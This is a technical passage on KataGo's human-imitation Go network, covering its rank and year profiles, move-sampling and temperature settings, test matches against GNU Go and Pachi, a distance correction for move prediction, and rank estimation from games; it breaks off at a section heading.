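Their own chess results support the idea that the useful part of the search approximates human reading. Search improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points around 1500 and 1.1 points around 1900. In the highest band, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games, though there were few of these. Stronger players and players with more time presumably look further ahead, so a network without search accounts for less of what they see.

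The Go network had learned only from professionals and had no rank input, so it could not take the place of KaTrain's kyu-level opponents.

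## KataGo's human model of 2024 and how it is used

In July 2024, David Wu released a network for KataGo that imitates amateurs from 20 kyu to 9 dan as well as professionals of different periods. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* describes it as a supervised learning model, which is why it is called Human SL in the documentation. Its file name is b18c384nbt-humanv0.

In the announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, Wu wrote that by imitating human moves, KataGo was catching up with what other programs had done before self-play training took over. Unlike those programs, KataGo used one network for every rank, and people could use that network alongside KataGo's normal analysis. Wu also hoped the network's more modern design would make it more accurate.

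### One network and its profiles

The file name stands for 18 blocks of layers and 384 channels, the grids that each block passes to the next. KataGo's self-play networks had the same structure from early 2023. The human model differs in the games it learned from and in one extra input, the profile, which specifies whose move it should predict. For each position and profile, it gives:

- a probability for every point on the board and for passing
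- the chance of winning and the expected final score
- an estimate of how much those two figures may still change as players of that profile continue the game.

KataGo's guide lists four kinds of profile.

| Example | Whose moves the model predicts |
|---|---|
| rank_5k | 5 kyu amateurs who play modern openings |
| preaz_5k | 5 kyu amateurs who play the openings of 2016, before AlphaZero |
| rank_5k_1d | Black at 5 kyu against White at 1 dan, each aware of the other's level |
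| proyear_1950 | professionals and strong insei (trainee professionals) around 1950 |

The profiles cover amateur ranks from 20 kyu to 9 dan and years from 1800 to 2023. The two-rank profiles, which also exist in a pre-AlphaZero version, are useful for handicap games, in which White often has to try moves that would fail against an equal opponent. According to the guide, the model may behave badly if the players are more than nine ranks apart, or if the ranks don't fit the handicap, because its training data included few such games. The usual maximum handicap is also nine stones.

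The guide does not specify which server's ranks the profiles follow. One person's ranks on different servers can differ by five, so "5 kyu" is only a rough setting until someone tests it against players.

### The training games

Neither the guide nor the release notes name the game collections used to train the model. They also omit the number of games, the share of games at each rank, and the model's accuracy on held-out games.

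Wu produced the training data with a new KataGo command that converts SGF files, and released the command without documentation. The release history that includes KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) shows that an update in April 2025 improved how the command handles files from GoGoD and Fox. Those two collections would fit the professional and amateur profiles well, so the model may have been trained on them, but the update came out nine months after the model and doesn't prove it.

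Because of this gap, nobody outside the project can check whether the model trained on the older games used to test its accuracy. The 55.5% accuracy that Carlson measured on professional games from 2025 is unaffected, because those games were played after Wu released the model. The test on professional games from 2014 and 2015, which gave 52.1%, could include games from the training data. If it does, the overlap didn't help much, since that accuracy is the lower of the two.

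No newer human network had appeared by late 2026. The July 2024 model is the only human-trained network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, and KataGo's news up to September 2026 is about self-play networks. Those networks switched to a transformer design in August 2026, so the human model has an older design than KataGo's current networks. Its latest profile year is 2023. Wu also published the model in a form that developers can train further on their own games.

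### From 20 kyu to 9 dan in one position

The release notes show how the predictions of a less-trained version of the model change with rank in a single position, with Black to move.

At 20 kyu, the model's most likely move is J17, which simply follows White's last stone and touches it. At 1 dan, the model favours H17 or H16, which spoil or split White's shape nearby, and gives some probability to other moves that probe loose white stones. At 9 dan, its first choice is G14, a specific weak point in White's position. KataGo's normal analysis also rates G14 as one of the best moves.

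Wu chose this position to show off the model, so we can't tell from it how reliable the differences are. The example does agree with how people play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared human games from 2018 and 2019 at ranks from 18 kyu to 9 dan. The weakest players played close to the previous move and often in contact with the opponent's stones. Stronger players made fewer such moves and switched to other parts of the board more readily.

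The release notes compare the model's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". Its predictions for 9 dan players should therefore be less accurate than those for other ranks in positions where a strong player would read ahead.

### Why the year matters

The clearest change between professional years involves the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges in a corner. When a player holds a corner with a single stone on the 4-4 point, the opponent can invade at 3-3 and live. The invader gets a small, safe territory, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

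Professionals used to consider this a bad trade early in the game because the wall was worth more than the corner. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of the textbook sequence. This left its corner a little less secure, but it also left the opponent's wall weaker.

The professional Michael Redmond, quoted by the American Go Association, counted early 3-3 invasions in just two of the 60 online games that AlphaGo Master played against professionals, but about 40 invasions in a later set of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (Lin, 2017) reports that the invasion kept appearing in professional games by May 2017. Another American Go Association article describes top players, including Ke Jie, invading as early as move three, which a teacher would have strongly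 objected to a year earlier.

The human model learned this change from the game records. In a video that Wu made during testing, its predictions for professionals shift sharply towards the 3-3 invasion as the year advances through 2017 and 2018. This timing fits when professionals gained access to strong programs. At first they had only AlphaGo's published games to study. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) dates the first open-source programs of similar strength to October 2017, and from then on players could look up a program's reply in any position.

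A network without the year as an input would have to average over both periods. Suppose professionals invaded in 2% of suitable positions before the change and in 40% afterwards, and half the training positions came from each period. The best single prediction would be 21%, which is wrong by 19 percentage points for both periods.

Studies of professional play disagree about how much AI changed it, partly because they measure different things. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) found that professionals agreed with a program's preferred moves much more often after 2016. Agreement grew mainly in the first 50 moves and more slowly later in the game, where positions are too varied to copy. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves.

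Beheim's analysis focuses on the first two moves of each game, so even a 3-3 invasion at move three falls outside it. Both findings could therefore be correct, since professionals could keep starting their games in much the same way and still play the corners very differently.

The year affects more than the opening. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the unsettled groups and areas on the board depend on one another. In professional games, this dependence was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began rising after 2008, before AlphaGo, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level.

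*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that their quality rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. A later profile year should therefore produce slightly stronger play as well as newer openings.

Fashions in play also changed before computers mattered. Beheim describes a reply at K16 that grew more popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 the famous professional Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

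The model has much less to learn from for the earliest years. In GoGoD, games from before 1945 are almost entirely Japanese, and the oldest periods have only a few players per year. If Wu's data is similar, a profile such as proyear_1800 imitates a small group of players. The shortage of games is presumably why each professional profile also draws on the surrounding years.

### Playing like a given rank

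KataGo normally loads two networks, its usual self-play network and the human model. To imitate a player of a certain rank, the guide recommends these steps.

1. Choose the profile.
2. Set the option ignorePreRootHistory to false, so that the human model receives the recent moves.
3. Ask for the human model's probabilities in the current position. One visit is enough.
4. Pick a move at random according to those probabilities.

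KataGo's analysis normally leaves earlier moves out of the network's input so that the order of play doesn't bias its evaluation. But people react to the last few moves, so a network that imitates them needs those moves as input.

The random choice in the last step preserves human mistakes. If 30% of 5 kyu players would make a certain blunder, the program makes it 30% of the time. If it always played the most probable move, it would never make that blunder and would probably be stronger than the people it imitates, for the same reason that Maia's networks played above their rating bands.

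The human model can replace the usual network entirely and run its own tree search, but this makes it worse at imitating weaker players, because even a few visits typically solve tactics they would miss. According to the guide, one visit with random choice gives the closest match up to mid-to-high dan level, and beyond that the model starts to need search to match the players' strength.

KataGo can average the human model's predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which makes them slightly better but slightly slower. It can also use its usual network to decide when to pass, because some profiles pass too early.

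### Playing better in the same style

KataGo combines the human model's move probabilities with the results of a search for players who want an opponent that has human habits but is stronger than the raw model.

1. Set KataGo to spend about half of its search on moves that people are likely to play, even when they lose a lot. These extra visits are "weightless", meaning that they don't count in the evaluation of the position.
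2. For each move, take its human probability and its utility, which combines win probability and score.
3. Pick a move at random, with a probability proportional to

human probability × e^(utility / 0.5).

This is the exponential rule from Jacob and colleagues, with λ set to 0.5. Their search used a value network trained on human games, but here the utilities come from KataGo's superhuman value network. The rule can therefore make a move less likely because of a flaw that no person would notice.

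The table shows how much of its human probability a move keeps, compared with the best move, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The values are based only on win probability, not the score.

| Win probability lost | Divisor 0.5 | Divisor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 82% | 37% |
| 25 percentage points | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50 percentage points | 14% | under 0.01% |

With the suggested divisor of 0.5, small human errors keep almost all their weight, and even a move that lowers the chance of winning by 50 percentage points keeps a seventh of its weight. A much smaller divisor removes the blunders, but it also removes many moves that people ordinarily prefer.

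The guide also suggests giving the score more weight in the utility. This probably matters most once a game is decided, when wasting points barely changes the win probability.

Lowering the temperature is another way to make the program stronger. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the human probabilities and rescales them, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. This makes rare blunders less likely, along with rare good moves, but when the most popular move is a mistake, it remains the most likely choice.

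An example configuration from August 2024 uses search with the 9 dan profile. KataGo's release notes describe the result as "possibly mildly-superhuman", with a noticeable human bias in its style.

### Search that expects human replies

In the previous method, the human model affects which move the program plays. It can also change which continuations the search explores. KataGo then uses about 90% of its visits after the first move to explore lines that people of the chosen profile would probably play, and these visits do count in the evaluation. The usual network still evaluates the position at the end of each line.

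Suppose a move sets a trap. If the opponent finds the one correct reply, the program's win probability is 40%, and after any other reply it is 90%. A normal search soon concentrates on the correct reply and values the move at about 40%. But if only 20% of 5 kyu players would find that reply, a search that followed their choices exactly would value the move at

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%.

The real figure would be lower, because KataGo still uses its usual network to allocate some visits and limits how many go to very bad replies.

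KataGo can also apply this to the opponent's moves alone. It then searches for its best moves against a player who is likely to make mistakes, which could help White in a handicap game or lead the program to play tricks. The guide suggests trying the two-rank profiles here, but warns that the method might not work, or might work "too" well and backfire. An obvious danger is that the opponent finds the right reply. As of July 2024, few people had tried either version, and the guide reports no test games.

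### Why its win estimates are biased

The human model's estimates of win probability and score are less reliable than its move predictions. It learned them from the results in the game records, which depend on the players as well as the position.

Handicap games are the simplest case. White is usually the stronger player, and some servers give Black fewer stones than the difference in skill requires. If White wins 60% of the recorded games with a certain handicap, the model learns to predict a 60% chance of White winning at that handicap, even if the stones would give Black a clear advantage against an equal opponent.

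In even games, the problems come after a large swing or in extreme positions. A player who has just lost a big group may resign at once, or play badly out of frustration, which Go players call going on tilt. The records then include losses from positions that a calmer player could have won.

The ranks in the records can also be wrong. Some players deliberately keep a rank below their real strength (sandbaggers), others hold one that is too high (airbaggers), and some secretly use an AI program. If a player ranked 3 dan makes a comeback with a program's help, the model learns that 3 dan players can make such comebacks.

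These errors also affect move prediction, but less directly. A resignation adds no false moves to the record, whereas the result of a game is the target for every position in it.

This hardly matters in KataGo's normal setup, because the usual network supplies the evaluations and the human model supplies only the move probabilities. It matters more for an idea from the *KataGo v1.15.x* discussion, where one player suggested having KataGo estimate who would have won an abandoned game if people of the two players' ranks had continued it. The human model is the natural choice for this because the estimate depends on how people play, but its biased results would also do the most harm here.

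### Game review and rank estimation

Go programs usually rank a player's mistakes by how many points they lose. The human model can be used to estimate how avoidable they were. The guide suggests taking the difference between a move's score and the average score of the moves that players of the same rank would choose, then dividing it by the standard deviation.

A 5 kyu player might lose ten points in each of two positions. In the first, the human model gives the best move a 50% probability, a move that loses two points 30%, and the ten-point mistake 20%. The average loss is 2.6 points with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the mistake is about 1.9 standard deviations worse than average. In the second, 90% of 5 kyu players would make the same ten-point mistake and 10% would find the best move. The average loss is 9 points with a standard deviation of 3, so the mistake is only a third of a standard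 deviation worse than average, and the first mistake is probably the better one to study.

Another suggestion is to look for mistakes that someone four ranks higher would be much less likely to make. A player in the forum discussion similarly said that a 12 kyu player gets lost in superhuman variations but could learn from good moves that a 5 kyu player would find. The guide offers these measures as ideas to try and does not report whether players who use them improve faster.

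The model can also estimate a player's rank from a game. Wu's suggestion was to add up, for each rank r, the logarithms of the probabilities that its profile gave to the player's moves:

S(r) = Σ log p(move | position, r).

A softmax then turns these sums into a probability for each rank. Suppose the only candidates are 5 kyu and 1 dan, and the player has made three moves. The 5 kyu profile gave those moves probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, and the 1 dan profile gave them 20%, 30% and 30%. Multiplying each profile's probabilities gives 0.006 and 0.018, and dividing each by their total gives 25% for 5 kyu and 75% for 1 dan.

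One strange move can overturn this estimate. If the player's fourth move has a probability of 0.1% at 5 kyu and 0.001% at 1 dan, the estimated probability that the player is 5 kyu jumps to 97%. Wu doubted that the model's probabilities could be trusted for such surprising moves and suggested limiting their effect. Wu had not tried the method at the time and did not know how well it would work.

Other programs soon adopted the model as an opponent. A month after the release, TristanCacqueray (2024), in *Support "Human-Like" model*, asked for KaTrain to support it. Another user got it working by replacing the usual network, but KaTrain then used the human model for analysis too. Version 1.17 of KaTrain has separate human-like and historical professional opponents, which players set by strength or by year. According to GoWrite's *Change of the Engine*, the developer of the app Hactar Go had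 trained a human-level network but switched to KataGo's, and warned users that opponents might become easier or harder to beat.

### The argument about cheating

Some players on the OGS forum objected to the release because they expected it to help cheaters. Servers can compare a suspect's moves with a strong program's choices. One player argued that this comparison reveals little if the cheater's program plays like a person.

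Wu replied that human-like programs of dan strength had existed since about 2013. Wu thought the human model might mainly make copying more convenient for people who copy nearly every move, since it works inside the tools that players already use. Others play their own moves and check a program only occasionally, to see who is ahead or to avoid a blunder. Wu doubted that the model would make them much harder to catch, because small differences in style were already weak evidence. Wu understood that chess sites also look at how long players take to move, how they move the mouse, and whether they switch windows.

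The player who had raised the objection was not convinced, because a cheat could set the program slightly above the opponent's level and run it on a separate screen, where the server would detect no mouse movements or window changes. The release also makes move timing a little less useful as evidence of cheating, since it added an optional random delay before KataGo's moves, shorter on average for obvious ones, to make its pace feel more natural.

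Wu's history shows that cheaters could imitate dan players long before 2024. This only partly answers the objection, because the older programs needed a separate network or bot for each level, while KataGo's human model can be set to any rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan. Neither side had figures on how often people cheated before or after the model's release.

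## How the human model plays whole games, 2024 to 2026

KataGo's guide recommends drawing the human model's moves at random from its probabilities, but it gives no test games showing how strong the resulting player is. In the announcement thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, one player asked for data comparing the profiles' strength with the ratings of the people in the training games, and nobody offered any. Hsueh and Ikeda ran such a test later that year. They would have preferred human opponents, but it is hard to collect enough games with people, so they used programs whose ranks are fairly well known as opponents.

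### Matches against GNU Go and Pachi

Hsueh and Ikeda tested the human model against GNU Go, which they put at about 8 kyu on KGS, and against Pachi at its settings for 3 kyu and 2 dan. For each opponent, they set the model to the profile of the same rank with pre-AlphaZero openings. The model chose its moves without looking ahead, either always playing the most probable move or sampling from its probabilities. Each pairing played 200 games, alternating colors.

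| Opponent | Profile | Wins, always the top move | Wins, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28% |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 2 dan | 96% | 24.5% |

Two players of the same rank should each win about half their games. The margins of error are between 2 and 7 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain these results. The model was between one and three ranks too strong when it played its top move, and less than one rank too weak when it sampled, using the AlphaGo developers' conversion of 230 Elo points to a rank. That conversion comes from dan-level play and is only a rough guide at 8 kyu.

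The sampling player's shortfall could also come from a mismatch between rank scales. GNU Go's 8 kyu is a KGS rank, but the profiles may follow Fox, where the same player can hold a higher rank. If so, a sampling player that is half a rank too weak on the KGS scale may be as strong as the people it imitates, or stronger. The two ways of choosing a move differ by about two ranks at 8 kyu and three in the other two pairings. This difference doesn't depend on the scale, because both used the same profile against the same opponent.

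### Why the top move is too strong

Hsueh and Ikeda compare playing the top move to a majority vote. In their example, a position has one winning move and one losing move, and six out of ten players find the winning one. A program that samples its moves wins 60% of the time, like the players, while one that always plays the top move wins every time.

The program can play the good move even when most players miss it. Suppose 40% of players choose the good move and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. Each mistake then has a probability of only 10%, so the good move is the top choice and the program plays it. *Transcendence* (2024) reports the same effect in chess, where a network trained on human games played better at a low temperature than the people it had learned from.

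A majority vote removes scattered errors like these, but not mistakes that most people share. If 70% of 8 kyu players would fall into the same trap, the program falls into it every time. A top-move player is therefore stronger overall than its profile but still makes the mistakes common at its rank. Hsueh and Ikeda's results suggest that amateurs lose many more games to scattered errors than to shared ones, at least against programs.

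### Why sampling is too weak

The weakness of sampling is harder to explain. Hsueh and Ikeda point out that a single terrible move can lose a game, and that the program has many chances to sample one over a whole game. But people make terrible moves too, and a model that exactly matched how often 8 kyu players choose each move would blunder as often as they do. The program must therefore be making mistakes that players of that rank don't make, or making the same mistakes more often. Hsueh and Ikeda allow for this, adding that the model may not have learned the frequencies well.

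The training loss suggests one place where such mistakes could come from. It punishes the network severely for giving almost no probability to a move that someone then plays. A network that can't tell which odd moves are possible is better off leaving a little probability on all of them. Suppose it leaves 0.005% on each of 200 pointless moves. Together they get 1%, and a player makes about 120 moves in a long game, so the chance of drawing at least one of them is

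1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%.

Giving pointless moves a small probability barely affects measures of prediction. Reserving 1% of the probability for them raises the average loss by about 0.01, while the total for the 1 kyu profile in Hsueh and Ikeda's data is about 1.9. Matching accuracy doesn't change, because the top move stays the same. A model can therefore predict single moves well and still lose most of its games through pointless moves.

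Lack of reading is another likely source. A person who cuts off an enemy group has often worked out the next few moves first. The network gives the cut a high probability because people often cut in positions that look similar, and it may then fail to find the follow-up.

A bad move also makes later bad moves more likely. Suppose the program fails to answer a threat at move 90 and loses 40 stones. Most people would resign, so the records contain few games that continue from there. The network must then predict moves in a kind of position that was rare in its training data, so its probabilities are less reliable.

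This can add up quickly. Suppose, as a simple model, that each move in a 120-move game has a 0.1% chance of leading the program into an unfamiliar position. If the program always recovered at once, it would make an average of 0.12 bad moves per game. If it never recovered and every later move was bad, the average would be about 7. In this worst case, the average number of bad moves grows roughly with the square of the game's length.

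Real games fall between these extremes. Amateur records are full of lost groups and strange fights, so the kyu profiles should handle messy positions better than a network trained only on professional games, a limitation that worried Araki and colleagues in 2007. Hsueh and Ikeda did not measure how far their games departed from the records, so compounding errors are a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the losses.

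### A temperature between the two

The natural remedy is a compromise between sampling moves and always playing the top move. Hsueh and Ikeda did this by raising the model's probabilities to a power ρ (rho), equivalent to using a temperature of 1/ρ. They also corrected the model's tendency to play too far from the previous move, as described below. The table shows the share of games won. Each entry is based on 100 games and has a margin of error of 5 to 10 percentage points.

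| Power ρ | Temperature | GNU Go, 8 kyu profile | Pachi, 3 kyu profile | Pachi, 2 dan profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampling) | 1 | 31% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 36% | 49% | 36% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 36% | 63% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 51% | 73% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 57% | 78% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 72% |
| infinite (top move) | 0 | 76% | 94% | 84% |

A power of 1.2 brought the 8 kyu and 2 dan profiles close to even, and 1.05 was enough for the 3 kyu profile. These are small changes. If the model gives three reasonable moves 50%, 30% and 19%, and a disastrous move 1%, a power of 1.2 changes the probabilities to about 54%, 29%, 17% and 0.5%. The choice among the reasonable moves is nearly the same, but the chance of at least one disaster in 120 such positions falls from 70% to about 45%. At a power of 2, it is about 3%. If rare disasters are the main reason that sampling loses,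 that would explain why such a small adjustment is enough.

Hsueh and Ikeda found no rule for choosing the power from the rank. With 100 games per setting, the true rate behind a result of 51% could be 42% or 60%, so even the powers that worked are rough estimates. It is also unclear why the 3 kyu profile needed less help. The model might be better at that rank, or Pachi's 3 kyu setting might be weaker than 3 kyu.

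Raising the power makes very unlikely moves rarer but does not rule them out. Hsueh and Ikeda therefore suggested discarding moves with very low probabilities, such as 0.1%, but had not tried it. KaTrain had used the same cutoff in 2020 with KataGo's ordinary policy and still made occasional blunders. A cutoff could help the human model more if most of its disastrous moves are ones that hardly anyone plays, but it would not remove a bad move with a probability of 5%.

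### Too far from the previous move

Hsueh and Ikeda also compared the model's moves with human moves in their sample of Fox games. Matching accuracy was usually highest when the profile was at or near the players' own rank, so the profiles capture real differences between ranks. But the model played much too far from the previous move.

They measured this with a distance Coulom used in 2007, which adds the horizontal gap from the last stone, the vertical gap and the larger of the two. A move right beside the last stone has a distance of 2, and a move three lines across and one line up has 7. Players of 1 kyu averaged 7.24, while the model, sampling from its 1 kyu profile in the same positions, averaged 10.70.

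To correct this, Hsueh and Ikeda multiplied each move's probability by a weight that depends on its distance d from the previous move, then rescaled the results:

- d of 4 or less: 0.1 + 10m
- d between 4 and 14: 0.1 + (14 − d) · m
- d above 14: 0.1

The number m sets the strength of the correction. At each rank, the researchers chose the value that brought the model's average distance closest to the players'. The chosen m was 0.25 for 16 kyu, 0.15 for 1 kyu and 0.03 for 9 dan, because strong players respond less locally.

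| Rank | Players' distance | Model's distance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 6.56 | 11.58 | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| 10 kyu | 6.74 | 11.04 | 44.4% | 50.2% |
| 1 kyu | 7.24 | 10.70 | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| 3 dan | 7.62 | 10.58 | 49.7% | 53.4% |
| 6 dan | 7.95 | 10.22 | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| 9 dan | 8.77 | 10.44 | 56.3% | 57.8% |

The likelihood also rose, by a third at 16 kyu and about 5% at 9 dan. These are large gains for a formula with one adjustable number.

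One of the 1 kyu games shows how the correction works. The players had been fighting on the right side since move 113. Black played R12 at move 119, and White answered right beside it at Q12, which Hsueh and Ikeda consider a natural continuation for a kyu player. The model gave Q12 a probability of only 7.7%, and gave 72% to J12, eight columns from R12, where White could break through Black's position.

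With m at 0.15, Q12 has a weight of 1.6 and J12 a weight of 0.1. The weighted values are 0.077 × 1.6 ≈ 0.123 for Q12 and 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 for J12. After rescaling so that all the moves add up to 100%, Q12 has 41.3% and J12 has 24.1%, so the model's top choice is now Q12, the move the player chose.

Better prediction made little difference to the results of whole games. With the correction, the sampling player won 31%, 37% and 29% of its games, compared with 28%, 38.5% and 24.5% before, and these differences are within the margin of error. Among the top-move players, only the 2 dan player's result changed clearly, falling from 96% to 84%. The correction moves probability from distant moves to nearby ones, which can also be disastrous.

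### Whether the model received the recent moves

The human model can take the locations of the last few moves as input if users turn that setting on, as KataGo's guide recommends for human-like play. Hsueh and Ikeda cite this guide but do not report which setting they used. They write that the model, unlike Maia, doesn't receive the positions from the last few moves. This could mean only that the network doesn't receive complete earlier boards, in which case it could still receive the locations of recent moves.

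A small example shows what would happen if the recent moves were missing. Two fights are going on, ten lines apart, and the last move is equally likely to have been in either. Players answer in the same fight 80% of the time, at a distance of 2, and otherwise switch to the other fight, at a distance of 20. Their average distance is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6.

A network given the last move can learn these proportions. A network given only the stones can't identify the current fight, so the best it can do is give each fight 50%. Its average distance is then 11, and it predicts half of the moves instead of 80%. It plays much too far away even though it has learned everything its inputs allow. Hsueh and Ikeda's correction, with m set to 0.03, would restore the 80%.

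This looks a lot like their results. A network that had received the last move could easily have learned how close to it people play, so an average error of three to five units would be surprising. The gap is also largest at the weakest ranks, where players answer locally most often and the missing information would matter most.

The comparison also included a network trained for Leela Zero on games by strong amateurs. Its moves were closer to the previous move than those of the human model or KataGo's usual network. Hsueh and Ikeda found this interesting but left the cause for later work. A possible clue is that Leela Zero copied AlphaGo Zero's design, in which the network receives the last several positions, so its input would show where the previous move was.

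The history setting therefore probably explains much of the gap. This is an inference, which could be tested by running the same Fox games through the model with the recent moves supplied. If most of the gap then disappears, the distance correction is substituting for an input the model already accepts, and the uncorrected accuracies in the table are too low. The match results would probably change less, since correcting the distance hardly affected them.

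### Passing too early

A program that samples its moves also has to decide when to pass. If it passes while the borders are still open, its opponent gets a free move, and if the opponent passes too, the game ends with points still to be gained. KataGo's guide warns that some of the weaker profiles can pass too early in this way. Older game records also differ in whether they include the final passes, so the model has learned from inconsistent examples of how games end.

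Even a small probability of passing on each move is enough to cause trouble, because it adds up over many moves. If the model has a 0.5% chance of passing on each of its last 60 moves, it has a 26% chance of passing at least once before the game is over.

The guide's remedy leaves this decision to KataGo's usual network.

1. Search the position with the usual network, using more than 50 visits.
2. If the best move found is a pass, then pass.
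3. Otherwise, sample from the human model's probabilities with the pass left out.

The program then stops when a very strong player would. It therefore finishes its games properly, but it no longer imitates people who stop too early or play on too long.

Hsueh and Ikeda do not mention this remedy, so their sampling players may have lost some games by passing early. Their distance correction could make the problem worse, because it gives passing a weight of 1, ten times the weight of a move far from the last one. If passing has a probability of 5% and all the remaining useful moves are far away, the correction raises the probability of passing to about 34%.

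### The ceiling at high dan

It is not known exactly at what rank the human model starts to need search to keep up with the players it imitates. KataGo's guide says only that this happens at a middling to high dan rank, and Hsueh and Ikeda's matches went no higher than the 2 dan profile. When the model always played that profile's top move, it beat Pachi by a margin that would put it at around 4 dan on KGS. This is close to the 4 or 5 dan that David Wu remembered older human-trained networks reaching without search.

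The model predicts the strongest amateurs best. In the Fox games, its accuracy was 40.0% at 16 kyu and 56.3% at 9 dan. Strong players agree on most moves, and a trained network can find many of those without reading ahead. But if five of a player's 120 moves in a game depend on a long calculation, a model that gets all five wrong will probably lose the game, even though its accuracy drops by only about four percentage points.

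Carlson found in 2026 that adding search results improved predictions of professionals' moves but not of strong amateurs' moves. This is consistent with the guide, because a model could need search to win as often as a 7 dan amateur even if search hardly improves its predictions on average.

If the network underrates a move because finding it requires reading ahead, lowering the temperature won't make the model play it. KataGo's 9 dan example adds search, but it may be superhuman and so too strong for that rank, which the model can't reach without search. Matching a 9 dan player requires something between no search and the example's setting, which the guide leaves users to find by experiment.

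### Reports from players

GNU Go and Pachi lose games differently from people. A person surprised by a move may panic or miss a simple capture, while Pachi runs its search again. A profile that scores 50% against Pachi could therefore score quite differently against people of the same rank.

The few reports from human opponents are anecdotes. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, someone who had been playing for a few months reported regularly beating profiles as strong as 10 kyu. They estimated their own rank at 18 to 20 kyu, were sure they could not beat a real 10 kyu player, and wondered whether they had configured the program wrongly. They linked to two of the games, and another player thought the poster's moves looked better than 20 kyu.

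A gap of eight ranks or more is far larger than the one Hsueh and Ikeda found, but they tested no profile weaker than 8 kyu. Someone in the thread attributed the gap to the training data, saying that most of the games came from players around 5 kyu, so the model had to extrapolate how beginners play, especially in the opening. They gave no source, and Wu has not published how many games there were at each rank. A wrong setting, missing recent moves or a player who underestimated their own strength could also explain the report.

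Hsueh and Ikeda wanted to have people rate how natural the corrected model's moves look, but their paper contains no such ratings. Collecting them would be feasible, since Shi and colleagues had nine players mark unnatural moves in Leela Zero's games. The ratings would also test something that matching accuracy does not measure. Rautureau's 2026 master's thesis, *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, criticises research in this field for treating play as a series of unrelated decisions. A program could jump between plans in a way that no 5 kyu player would, even if a 5 kyu player could have made each of its moves.

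### Later work on whole games

In 2025, Kuboki and colleagues, including Hsueh and Ikeda, used the profiles to estimate a player's rank from finished games rather than to play. They calculated how likely the player's moves were under each of ten profiles, from 10 kyu to 9 dan. They then trained a program to predict which of 11 rank groups the player belonged to, using these ten likelihoods, the points the player lost, and a strength score from a network by Chen and colleagues.

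The program identified the correct rank group 37.5% of the time from one game and 91.7% of the time from 20. Without the human model's profiles, accuracy with 20 games fell to 86.4%. But each set of 20 games came from many players in the same rank group, whose individual habits average out. With 15 games from a single player, accuracy was 63.2%, although the estimate was within one group of the correct one 96.6% of the time.

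The profiles were often most useful for distinguishing ranks other than their own. The 5 and 7 dan profiles gave the moves of 8 and 9 dan players almost the same likelihood, but the 2 kyu and 1 dan profiles separated the two ranks, because 9 dan players more often make moves that a much weaker player would not consider. This is encouraging for Wu's idea of estimating a player's rank with the model.

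A rank estimator could also check the human model's own games, but this one would need changes because it partly uses the human model. Moves sampled from the 5 kyu profile would look likely under that profile even if they were unlike a real player's. Only the parts of the estimator that don't use the human model, such as the points lost, would give independent evidence.

In *人間プレイヤーの着手を誘導する囲碁AIに向けて* (February 2026), Hsueh, Kuboki and Ikeda used the human model to influence how well an opponent plays. Their program, which is meant to act as a teacher, uses the model to predict the pupil's replies to a move, then calculates how many points the pupil can be expected to lose. For example, if the pupil has a 90% chance of answering correctly and a 10% chance of losing five points, the expected loss is half a point. The teacher can favour moves with a low expected loss to lead the game towards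 positions where good replies come naturally, or moves with a high expected loss to make the game harder.

They tested this with the program Pachi as the pupil. Pachi lost an average of 2.31 points per move without steering, 1.81 at the most helpful setting and 3.16 at the most difficult. The two settings in between fell in the expected order. The human model's predictions were therefore good enough to influence an opponent's mistakes over whole games, even though the model had learned from people and the opponent was a program.

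## Adding calculation to human move prediction, 2024 to 2026

Professionals often read several moves ahead before they choose, while KataGo's human model predicts from the position alone. It should therefore miss some of the moves that players find by reading. If so, adding search results should improve its predictions, and the size of the improvement gives a rough idea of how much reading contributes to a professional's choice. Jacob and colleagues had gained 0.7 percentage points this way with their own network.

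Hsueh and Ikeda tried something similar with the human model on 1,000 GoGoD games from 2012 and 1,000 from 2022. They set the model to the profile for each game's year and blended its probabilities with those of KataGo's self-play network.

| Games from | Human model's accuracy | Blend's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 55.5% | 56.8% | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 56.6% | 58.6% | 2.0 |

Hsueh and Ikeda call these results preliminary and do not report the weights of the blend or a margin of error. But at about 200 moves per game, each test covers about 200,000 positions, so chance is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The gain was larger in 2022, when professionals had been studying with strong programs for several years. They may have been playing moves they had learned from a program, which a self-play network would predict well.

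### Blending two policies

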